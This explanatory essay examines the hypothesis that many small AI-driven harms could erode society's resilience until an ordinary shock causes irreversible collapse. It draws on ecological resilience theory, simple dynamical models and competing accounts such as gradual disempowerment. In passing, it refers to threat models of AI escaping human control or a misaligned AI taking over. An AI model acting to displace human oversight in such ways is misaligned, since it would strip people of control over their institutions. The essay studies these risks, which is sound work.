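# Does AI wear down society's resilience until a shock causes collapse?

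## What resilience, thresholds and tipping points mean

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis, which holds that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms rather than a single decisive event. These harms would weaken connected parts of society until a triggering event caused an irreversible collapse. A healthier society would have survived the same event.

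The claim's vocabulary comes from ecology. From the 1970s on, ecologists tried to explain why fisheries, lakes and grasslands that looked healthy sometimes changed abruptly and then stayed changed. They borrowed the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's condition changes over time. The exact meanings of their terms matter here because a society can lose resilience in one sense of the word while gaining it in another, and it can decline badly without coming near a tipping point.

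### Stable states and what weakens them

Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, explain the basic ideas with a raft that carries people and has a weight on top. Floating upright is a stable state because the raft settles again after a small disturbance. The people can walk about safely if they do not go too far or all move at once. The range of positions from which the raft rights itself is the basin of attraction of the upright state.

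If someone adds to the weight a little at a time, the raft keeps floating upright, but its basin shrinks until a previously harmless step towards the side tips it over. With enough weight, the basin disappears and the raft flips whatever the people on it do. The step is a shock, and the weight is a slow driver, a condition that changes gradually and alters how stable the system is.

The raft stays upright because of balancing feedback, a response that counteracts a change. As one side dips, the water pushes up harder on it. Reinforcing feedback, a response that adds to a change, turns the raft over, as when a tilt sends people and cargo sliding to the lower side. A threshold, or tipping point, is the value beyond which reinforcing feedback outweighs balancing feedback and the system moves by itself to another state.

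One short equation has all of these features. It illustrates the idea and is no evidence about how any society behaves.

dx/dt = x − x³ − p

In this equation, x is how well a society functions, p is the accumulated stress on it, which pushes x down, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The units are arbitrary. The term x is the reinforcing feedback: the better a society functions, the better it can maintain the things that keep it functioning, so both improvement and decline reinforce themselves. The term −x³ is the balancing feedback. It is weak when x is near zero and grows stronger as x moves away from zero, which keeps x from rising or falling without limit.

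With no stress, functioning stays constant only at 1 (the good state), 0 and −1 (the bad state). From slightly above 0 it rises to 1, and from slightly below it falls to −1, so 0 is the edge of the good state's basin. The recovery rate, 3x² − 1, is 2 at the good state, so a small dip shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 1.15 units of time. More stress changes all of these numbers.

| Stress (p) | Good state | Basin edge | Shock that reaches the edge | Recovery rate |
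|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

At p = 0, a shock that lowers functioning by 0.5 takes the society from 1 to 0.5, which is above the edge, and it climbs back to 1. At p = 0.3, the same shock takes it from 0.79 to 0.29, just below the edge at 0.34, and it slides to a bad state at about −1.13. Someone who watched only functioning would have had little cause for alarm before the shock, because functioning had dropped by about a fifth, while the margin for shocks had dropped by more than half. At a p of about 0.385, the good state meets the edge and both vanish, and the society then slides to the bad state without a shock.

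If the stress goes away after the society has fallen into the bad state, the society stays there, because when p = 0 the bad state still exists at −1. It disappears only when p drops below about −0.385. Removing all the stress is therefore not enough, and conditions have to become better than they were before the trouble began. Ecologists call this hysteresis, meaning that undoing the change that caused a shift does not undo the shift.

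Hysteresis alone does not make a collapse irrecoverable, as the accumulative hypothesis requires. In the model, enough support always restores the good state, and so does a push large enough to lift x above 0 while stress is absent. A collapse is beyond recovery only if the fallen society can get neither, which is a further claim about its resources, its knowledge and the help available from outside. Hysteresis also differs from slow recovery. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling gave examples of both in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the paper that founded the field. Lakes recovered once sewage went elsewhere, but only gradually, because of the nutrients in their sediments. The herring of Lake Erie crashed in the early 1920s after heavy fishing and stayed scarce when the fishing eased, although the worst of the pollution came later. Holling took this as a sign that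 the stock had moved from one basin to another.

### Three conceptions of resilience

The last two columns of the table measure different things, but writers have called both resilience. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named them separately. Engineering resilience is how well a system resists disturbance near a stable state and, above all, how fast it returns to that state. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to a different state, controlled by other processes. The 1973 paper had already made this distinction in different terms, using "stability" for the speed of return and "resilience" for the capacity to persist.

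In 1991, the ecologist Stuart Pimm used "resilience" to mean the speed of return, measured by the time a displacement takes to shrink to a fixed fraction of its initial size. The appendix to Ludwig and colleagues' paper, *Return times and resilience*, explains the limits of this measure. In a linear system, the time is the same for small and large displacements, so a few small tests are enough. In a system with a basin edge, the time depends on the size of the displacement. In the worked model at p = 0, a tiny dip shrinks to a tenth of its size in 1.15 units of time, a dip of 0.5 takes about 1.7, and a dip of 0.95, which leaves the society barely inside its basin, takes about 3.7. After a slightly larger shock, the society never recovers. The appendix points out that anyone who infers safety under large shocks from safety under small ones would never see a reason for precautions.

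As stress rises in the model, the recovery rate and the margin for shocks fall together, so some researchers treat slow recovery as a warning sign. In real ecosystems, one can fall without the other. Holling's best example is the semiarid grassland of east and south Africa. Wild herds grazed it in short, intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over, and output rose and became more constant. Then woody shrubs took over the land after a drought of a kind the old mixture could survive. Ecological resilience, the margin for shocks, had fallen, even though Holling thought engineering resilience, the recovery rate, might have been high the whole time.

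The forests of eastern Canada show the reverse. The spruce budworm is very rare there for decades between outbreaks, but six times since the early 1700s the insect has multiplied and killed the mature fir. The outbreaks give spruce and birch room that fir would otherwise take, and the forest regrows and persists. Holling therefore argued that the forest's instability is the source of its resilience.

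Unlike grass and fir, people can discuss their situation, so Walker, Holling and colleagues widened the idea of resilience in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (2004). They define resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise during change while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They add adaptability, the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience, and transformability, the capacity to build a new system when the old one has become untenable. Their example of transformation comes from southeastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had degraded the range. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many ranchers took down their fences, removed the livestock and pooled the land into a few wildlife reserves for tourism and hunting. Carl Folke's review, *Resilience*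 (2006), takes the same approach and emphasises social learning, leadership and networks.

Adaptive resilience is a convenient name for this wider conception, the capacity to reorganise, learn and change structure while essential functions continue. It is broader than Walker and colleagues' definition of resilience because it includes part of what they call transformability. Researchers in the field often use the term resilience loosely. *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a collection of readings, includes a survey of ten definitions that all derive from Holling's original but differ greatly from it.

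The engineering, ecological and adaptive conceptions of resilience can give different verdicts on the same hospital network. Suppose its hospitals replace their separate record systems with one shared digital platform that backs itself up automatically. Outages that used to last an afternoon now end in ten minutes, so by the engineering measure the network has become more resilient. The hospitals then stop printing forms, and the clerks who knew how to run a ward on paper retire. A three-day outage, which the old hospitals would have got through, now closes the emergency departments, so by the ecological measure the network has become less resilient. Suppose also that during the outage the staff send all urgent cases to two sites and turn the others into clinics for routine care, and this works so well that they keep it. The network never returns to its former state, which counts as failure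 on the engineering measure and as a shift on the ecological one. On the adaptive conception the network has done well, because patients still get treatment and the staff have learned something.

Arguments about AI contain the same ambiguity. Someone who says AI makes society more resilient because faults get found and fixed faster may be right, and so may someone who says it makes society less resilient because people forget how to manage without it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how ready a country is for the risks of advanced AI. It assesses the capacity to cope with a shock separately from the capacity to adapt to it, because coping means preserving the existing system, while adapting can mean giving that system up.

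The accumulative hypothesis is mainly a claim about ecological resilience, since it concerns how large a shock a society can take. But whether a shift counts as collapse depends on the adaptive conception. A society that leaves its old stable state but goes on feeding, governing and protecting its people in some new way has not collapsed. Ecological resilience is not good in itself, because bad states can have it too, as Walker and colleagues remark. In the worked model, stress strengthens the bad state, raising its recovery rate from 2 at p = 0 to about 2.8 at p = 0.3.

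### Three routes to a shift

*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a system can leave its stable state. Conditions can slowly pass the threshold at which that state ceases to exist, as happens in the worked model at p = 0.385. A shock can push the system out of its basin while the stable state still exists, as one of size 0.5 does at p = 0.3. Or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up, although it would have adjusted to the same change at a slower pace. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping.

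Rate-induced tipping, in which the speed of a change causes collapse, cannot happen in the worked model. If p jumps instantly from 0 to 0.3, the society is still at x = 1, far above the new edge at 0.34, and it drifts down to 0.79. Speed alone can cause collapse only if changing conditions move the basin itself, so that a society that stays where it is ends up outside it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest forests as a possible case. If drought had worsened over centuries, drought-resistant trees would probably have had time to spread, but when it worsens over a few decades, their seeds cannot arrive soon enough and whole forests die back. They add that nobody has explicitly tested the idea in forests. Whether institutions face the same problem with AI depends on how fast they can adapt.

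The accumulative hypothesis combines the slow driver with the shock. Stress narrows the basin without causing a shift, until an event that would once have done no lasting harm causes one. Walker and colleagues point out that a system can cross a threshold either because the system moves or because the threshold does. In the accumulative hypothesis, stress moves the threshold most of the way towards the system, and the shock then pushes the system across it.

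Holling's 1973 paper contains the classic example of a system losing resilience before it collapses. Fishermen on Lake Michigan took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasite that had entered the lakes through a canal. Yet lampreys were very scarce when the trout collapsed, and the usual explanation is that fishing had already weakened the stock so much that a small additional loss was enough to make it collapse. Holling went further: "If it had not been the lamprey, it would have been something else." That sentence sums up the accumulative argument and also shows its weak point. It is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and nobody could check it against a Lake Michigan that had not been fished. Holling also conceded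 that his choice of examples was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

Small shocks can do as much damage as a large one if they come close together. At p = 0.3, two shocks of 0.25 in quick succession have the same effect as one of 0.5, while the same two far apart do no lasting harm. Recovery slows as stress rises, so a second shock becomes more likely to arrive before the effects of the first have faded. In human affairs, shocks may also be deliberate. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) applies these ideas to science as a social institution and adds a strategic adversary, absent from the ecological models, who picks the weak component and chooses how hard to press on it. An adversary such as a hostile government might also wait to attack until the institution is at its weakest.

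### Decline without a threshold

All of this supposes that the system has more than one stable state. Many systems do not, and for them a much duller equation will do:

dx/dt = 1 − p − x

Functioning now settles at 1 − p. Each bit of stress lowers it by the same amount, and it recovers from shocks of any size, always at the same rate. When the stress goes away, functioning rises along the same path it fell. Ludwig and colleagues describe a linear system of this kind and write that it "cannot fail us or surprise us". In the linear version of their raft example, the weight hangs below the raft instead of resting on top, so adding weight makes the raft sit lower in the water but never flips it.

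A smooth decline can still be a disaster if the stress is great enough. At p = 0.3 the smooth society functions worse than the one with a threshold, at 0.70 against 0.79. But after a shock of 0.5, the smooth society returns to 0.70 while the other slides to −1.13. If all the stress is then removed, the smooth society goes back to 1 while the other stays at −1. A record of gradual decline is therefore compatible with either equation. A sudden drop alone is also compatible with either, because a system with a single stable state can fall steeply over a narrow range of stress and climb back over that same range once the stress eases. A failure to recover after the cause has gone would be better evidence for a second stable state, provided that recovery is not just slow and that nothing else has changed in the meantime.

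Ludwig and colleagues note that some people would prefer the linear model because it is simpler, unless there were strong evidence against it. They themselves think it dangerous to assume, often without noticing, that nature will respond in proportion to what people do to it. Neither preference is evidence of how a society behaves. The cubic equation has two stable states and the linear one has one because modellers wrote them that way, and both leave out people who see the stress rising and act to reduce it. On the raft, as Ludwig and colleagues observe, the passengers can organise themselves to correct the balance, or rebuild the raft from loosely tied sections so that one part can flip without the rest.

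Evidence of a tipping point is hard to get even where the physics is well known. Phosphorus has been building up in the Baltic Sea since the industrial revolution, and Ludwig and colleagues thought the sea might be approaching a state that cutting phosphorus would not reverse. They could not test this, because there is only one Baltic and deliberately pushing it into that state was unthinkable. Sobkowicz describes a similar problem in science. Healthy totals of papers and researchers may hide slow damage, and the data are too fragmentary to show whether science is merely under strain or close to a tipping point. Indicators that could distinguish the two do not yet exist.

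## The case that AI erodes resilience until a shock brings collapse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a single event, in which someone builds a system far more capable than people, gives it the wrong goal and loses control of it. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity fails. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and argues that it overlooks another route to existential catastrophe.

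On the accumulative route to collapse, AI causes many disruptions, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure devices and lost jobs, none of which would threaten civilisation alone. Researchers usually class these as social or ethical risks rather than existential ones, because the damage is local and people recover from it. Kasirzadeh argues that people may be unable to recover from all of these harms together, even if they could recover from any one. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but together can change the climate irreversibly. If she is right, people who work on manipulative chatbots or biased software are also working on existential risk, and a regulator who assesses each harm separately will miss the largest danger.

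### From first disturbance to collapse

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. She describes four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a fault in an AI model or a mistaken trade.
2. **Spread through a network.** The fault reaches other systems that depend on the first.
3. **Compounding.** One program's errors become another's input, or a disturbance travels around a loop and returns larger. A government that steps up surveillance may provoke resistance, for example, and answer it with more surveillance.
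4. **Catastrophic transition.** The whole system passes a threshold and changes state.

These stages explain how one disturbance can grow, but not why later ones should be more dangerous. Kasirzadeh adds that the damage from earlier disturbances reduces the system's capacity to correct itself, so each new one is more likely to make existing problems worse.

The decisive hypothesis has the same stages as the accumulative one, but Kasirzadeh identifies three differences. A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, while an accumulative one starts with many ordinary AI systems. The superintelligence can reach every part of society, whereas the ordinary systems affect particular clusters of subsystems, and their effects spread only along certain paths. A decisive catastrophe also accelerates in one direction from the start because nothing holds the superintelligence back,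 while an accumulative one develops slowly and unevenly. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag, with temporary recoveries along a worsening trend. A few good years would therefore not refute her hypothesis, and only a long record could show whether the trend exists.

She sets her illustration in 2040. By then, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. After this erosion, an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

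The trigger fits the hypothesis badly. Kasirzadeh refers to a "modest perturbation" in her introduction, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents might cripple even a highly resilient society. A collapse is evidence of lost resilience only if society would have survived the same shock earlier. She also presents the attack as the culmination of years of worsening cyberattacks, so the same process weakens society and produces the shock. That would make collapse more likely, but it would also make it harder to separate the effect of society's weakness from that of the attack's size.

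### The argument as six premises

Kasirzadeh does not set out her argument as a list of premises, but it can take this form:

1. AI causes harms faster than societies repair them.
2. These harms reduce society's capacity to correct itself.
3. Subsystems depend on one another so closely that failure in one spreads to others.
4. Society has a threshold beyond which it moves by itself to a much worse state.
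5. When society is near that threshold, a shock arrives of a size it would once have survived.
6. The collapsed society cannot recover.

The conclusion depends on every part of the hypothesis. Without a threshold, the result is a long decline, and if recovery is possible, the result is a terrible but temporary disaster. Some writers who adopt the hypothesis have dropped parts of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms, with weakening resilience and a critical event, but models it as AI displacing workers until they cannot afford to live. That account has no shock and is closer to gradual disempowerment, the idea that people slowly lose influence over their own institutions. Evidence for such a decline would not show that a shock could bring collapse.

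### Harm and repair

The premise that harms outpace repair concerns engineering resilience, because it compares the speed of damage with the speed of recovery. Testing it would require records of both over many years. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year and society repairs a quarter of the outstanding damage each year. The damage rises towards 40 units and levels off, because repairs then equal new harm. If society repaired only a tenth each year, the damage would level off at 100. A steady flow of harm stops accumulating in both cases, so the premise depends on either increasingly harmful use of AI or a loss of the capacity for self-correction.

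Repair may be slow because people cannot fix harms they do not notice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why gradual harms escape attention. The first is that they produce no striking event to report. The second is that their cause is uncertain. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the loneliness, responding to it or both. The third is that they are hard to measure, because researchers can easily repeat tests of single answers but not studies of how a person's judgement changes over months. The paper argues for long-term studies on these grounds and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. The same obstacles would also hide a harmless trend, so it is hard to confirm or dismiss the premise that harm is accumulating.

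Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account makes matters worse. This is a fair description of the 2040 scenario, in which nobody mounts an effective response in the years before the blackout, but it is less fair to the paper as a whole. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh expects balancing feedback to contain the process at first and asks how anyone could tell when it no longer can.

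### Spirals of lost capacity

The strongest argument that balancing feedback could fail comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025). It argues that people may not stop a problem even once it becomes bad, because some threats damage the capacity to respond to them. Organised criminals who take over a city intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and patients then die of infections that a healthy body would survive. The HIV example has the same structure as the accumulative hypothesis, in which gradual damage leaves a system unable to withstand an ordinary shock.

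The post divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (being able to do it), and coordination (getting people to act together). A society can lose any one of these and keep the others, as when it understands a problem but is too divided to act. The point of no return usually comes well before the end, while people still have considerable power but less than they need to contain the threat.

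This is mostly an argument about adaptive resilience, because it concerns the ability to learn and reorganise. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt believe that most existential risks involve a spiral of this kind, but they concede that "we don't have a tight argument". They also count takeovers by misaligned AI among the likely cases, so evidence of spirals would not favour the accumulative hypothesis over the decisive one. Many harms also leave the capacity to respond intact. A bank that loses money to a deepfake scam, for example, may improve its checks afterwards. The premise about self-correction holds only if AI's harms fall largely on the capacities people would use to fix them.

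Two economic models formalize this idea. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) start from the fact that a good decision takes both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People often acquire the two together. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to what medicine knows. If AI gives accurate advice about each case, the doctor has less reason to do that work. Individual decisions improve, but people contribute less to the shared general knowledge that AI itself depends on.

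If people cut their effort sharply enough, the model has two stable states, one rich in general knowledge and one in which that knowledge disappears. More accurate AI widens the range of starting conditions that lead to the bad state, and above a certain accuracy the good state no longer exists, so collapse requires no shock. Below that accuracy, the model resembles the accumulative hypothesis, because a sudden loss of knowledge could push the community into the bad state. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn reduce the range of conditions that lead to the bad state.

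The argument depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the model's creators did not estimate, as Kallel and El Louadi point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, where researchers cannot count it. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems that add more to common knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi note that if people did this systematically, the mechanism would fail.

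Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. This capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1. It grows when people explore and experiment, and decays when they do not. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the equations are:

dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z, where s = 0.85 − 0.6a

Here a is the intensity of AI use and s is how much people still explore. Solving for the points where z stays constant gives the following values.

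| AI use (a) | Capacity that society can sustain | Level below which capacity decays to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Above 0.583 | None | Any level |

Moderate use lowers capacity slightly but greatly narrows the safety margin, as stress did in the previous section's worked model. The table also shows that a society that cannot function without AI is in much more danger of a permanent loss than one that can switch it off. If people give up AI completely, capacity recovers unless it has already fallen below 0.05. If they can only cut their use to 0.5, it must still be at least 0.29 to recover.

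Battu did not fit these numbers to data, and the threshold comes from an assumption that capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it remains. Under some other assumptions, capacity recovers smoothly. The effect also reverses if AI makes people explore more, for example by offering competing hypotheses for them to judge. Battu proposes testing the idea directly by bringing groups to the same level of AI assistance through different histories, then giving them unfamiliar problems. If only the current level of assistance affects their performance, there is no hidden stock of capacity to lose.

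### Connections and thresholds

The premise about close connections concerns the ecological resilience of society as a whole, meaning how large a failure in one subsystem the others can absorb. Maps of dependencies and records of how far past failures spread could help test it. This premise and Kasirzadeh's view that ordinary AI systems affect only particular clusters can both be true if some connections matter only in a crisis. The argument needs both, because the damage has to stay separate enough to build up without causing alarm but still be connected enough to bring everything down together. For example, distrust of official information does not interrupt the electricity supply, but in a long blackout the authorities need people to believe instructions about water, fuel and hospitals.

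The threshold is also a matter of ecological resilience, and it is the part Kasirzadeh leaves most open. She says that setting a value for any threshold is outside the scope of her paper, but suggests that risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and continuous monitoring could help to set one. These methods could locate a threshold if one exists, but agreement among experts about where it lies would not show that it exists. Showing that would require the kind of evidence described earlier, a lasting failure to recover after the pressure has gone.

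Kasirzadeh also calls for dynamic models of how the feedbacks interact, tested against historical data and experiments, and for early warning signals, which researchers have not yet identified. She does not estimate the probability of an accumulative catastrophe and says only that there is no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a decisive one. The models of knowledge and adaptive capacity partly provide what she asks for, but each covers a single capacity, and neither includes how the economy, politics and the military affect one another.

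### An ordinary load on a damaged structure

The premise about the trigger says that society's ecological resilience has fallen. Sobkowicz, whose subject is science as an institution, borrows a formula from engineering that shows how this could happen:

effective stress = stress / (1 − damage)

Damage runs from 0 for an intact structure to 1 for a broken one. A bridge built to carry twice its normal load will collapse under normal traffic when damage reaches 0.5, because the remaining material then bears double the stress. When different kinds of damage combine, the version for brittle materials multiplies the intact fractions. If corrosion alone causes damage of 0.3, the effective stress rises by 43% and the bridge stands. If fatigue causes another 0.3, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the strength remains, the effective stress slightly more than doubles, and the bridge falls. This illustrates the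 accumulative claim, because the bridge could survive either kind of damage but not both.

Damage also grows faster as effective stress rises. If its growth rate is proportional to the cube of effective stress and the load is constant, a structure spends 59% of its life reaching a damage of 0.2 and goes from 0.5 to complete failure in the last 6%. Inspectors who extrapolated from the early years would greatly overestimate how long it will last.

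The comparison's obvious weakness is that steel does not repair itself. Damage can only increase in these equations, so applying them to a society assumes that harms outpace repair. Sobkowicz recognises this and adds ecological models that allow recovery, but warns that repairing an institution is often much slower than damaging it.

AI plays only a small part in this account of science. Most of the pressures are older: competition for grants, rewards for novelty over checking, and large numbers of weak papers. Science's ability to correct its own errors was already in doubt in 2015, when a large project replicated only 36 of 97 published psychology findings. Sobkowicz treats generative AI as a newer pressure that may lead people to consult chatbots instead of experts and may fill journals with machine-written text. The size of its net effect on trust in science is unknown, and researchers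 disagree about whether the effect is good or bad. The case therefore supports the general idea that an institution can weaken while its statistics look healthy, but it is poor evidence that AI is the cause.

To test the premise about the trigger, researchers would need to compare similar shocks in the same society before and after it came to rely on AI, or in otherwise similar societies that relied on it to different degrees. If shocks of the same size did more damage when reliance on AI was greater, that would support Kasirzadeh's argument.

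### No way back

The claim that a collapse would be irrecoverable is much stronger than the claim that a collapse would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) does not count a civilisation-scale disaster as existential if people survive, keep or can restore enough of civilisation's capacity, and can still direct their own affairs. Kasirzadeh's main support for the stronger claim is that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation that fell. A collapse is therefore more likely to reach everywhere and leave no unharmed region to send help, but this greater reach does not show that the survivors would be unable to rebuild on their own.

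The premise draws on two conceptions of resilience. The ecological one explains why a collapsed society might not recover, and the adaptive one is the criterion for whether it has collapsed. The relevant evidence is how societies have fared after losing most of their institutions, and whether they kept the knowledge and resources to build new ones.

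## The case that decline is smooth or meets resistance

The accumulative hypothesis depends on a threshold and a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an equally permanent loss without either, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions that keep working. Jedlička criticises both accounts and expects people to fight back long before either outcome.

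### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and boycott. They put more weight on a less visible reason: institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and pay them, and the workers' spending then decides much of what firms produce. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep the guards loyal. Ideas need people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

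This dependence starts to end when AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person. A firm that keeps people in the job loses business to firms that do not, and a state that keeps them falls behind its rivals, so replacement goes ahead even if nobody wants the overall result. People stop training for work they expect to disappear, which makes the next replacement easier. As wages shrink, households buy less, and more of the economy produces things for AI-run businesses. Governments tax AI profits instead of wages and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Machines replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order. Ideas that AI systems write, select and pass on can spread without benefiting their human audience.

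One objection is that institutions check one another, as when states regulate markets. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can carry harm, and cite the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence policy and public attitudes. Solving a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, people can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. A follow-up essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, adds that experts on one institution tend to expect another to step in, although all the institutions are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

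In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. Their paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and exchange between tribes now flourish in some ways while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food. In a simplified model that the paper reproduces, wages first rise with automation, then collapse before automation is complete.

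Kulveit and colleagues argue that regimes that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually fallen because they still relied on the people they were failing. A regime that relied on AI instead could last. Kasirzadeh treats collapse as the disaster, but in this account it is a safeguard that AI could remove, and the bad state that follows may have plenty of ecological resilience.

### Permanent loss without a threshold

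In the worked model with two stable states, damage is hard to undo because the society has fallen into another basin. A simpler equation gives lasting loss with no second basin:

dh/dt = −ph

Here h is people's share of influence, starting at 1, and p is the pressure to replace them. If p is 0.05 a year, h falls to 0.61 after ten years and 0.37 after twenty, with no sudden drop. If the pressure then stops, h stays at 0.37, because only p lowers it and nothing in the equation raises it. In a society with a single stable state, h would climb back to 1, and in one that had crossed a threshold, it would keep falling.

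The equation assumes that nobody wins influence back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that doing so would take votes, money, skills or the power to strike, which people have been losing. In a later paper, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo adds that people who delegate decisions lose the ability to make them, and that resistance becomes steadily harder.

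Even so, a large loss is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts disempowerment as existential only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. At h = 0.37, they might still have such means. There may be some lower level at which they become too weak to stop the replacement, but h would fall at the same rate before and after crossing that threshold, so no sudden change would mark it. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such tipping points as an open research question.

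The historical evidence for this process is thin. The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and tend to answer less to citizens whose taxes they do not need. This supports the claim that citizens have more influence when the state depends on them, but rentier states still need human guards and officials. Labour's steady share of GDP shows that a century of earlier automation did not start the process. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may replace human thinking in all areas. Their conclusion therefore depends on how fully AI replaces people.

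*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of language models, suggests an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win work because they are efficient, while the people in them drift from their own values, important work could stop reflecting what people want long before AI does it alone. Deferring to an assistant amounts to such drift only when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to judgements that are not really theirs.

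*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for correction to work. The post argues that misjudging this would undermine the rest of their framework, including its remedies. Kulveit and colleagues do say in a footnote that institutions satisfy people only partly. If ordinary people already have little influence, they have less of it to lose to AI, but they are also less able to resist.

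### Whether people would push back

More broadly, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios are technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the main cause of events and society as passive. He prefers an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

This criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length, propose taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, and believe that people can still intervene. They expect these efforts to weaken because any rule that sacrifices profit gives firms a reason to evade it. They barely discuss open conflict, beyond suggesting that AI-run policing could suppress protest. Jedlička thinks a slide into disempowerment without serious attempts at revolt is unlikely, and describes several mechanisms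 that could redirect the slide, some of which could also make matters worse.

People act on their interpretation of AI's effects, whether or not it is correct, so the cause of a round of layoffs may matter less politically than whom the public blames. Their reaction could bring a change of course before the damage is severe. But interpretation can also create reinforcing feedback, as in Jedlička's own example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

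Beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. The Luddites attacked textile machinery in England in 1811–1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, film and television writers have bargained and gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it against those it has displaced. These cases are stronger evidence that people resist than that they succeed. Jedlička says that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. Reversals of democratic backsliding may be a better guide to whether organised resistance can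 restore institutions.

Lock-in, the tendency of early choices to become hard to undo, can also work for or against human control. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a struggle over the width of railway tracks, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. An early rule that keeps people in charge of important decisions could last in the same way, but so could an early decision to hand them over, and a ratchet depends on that kind of lock-in.

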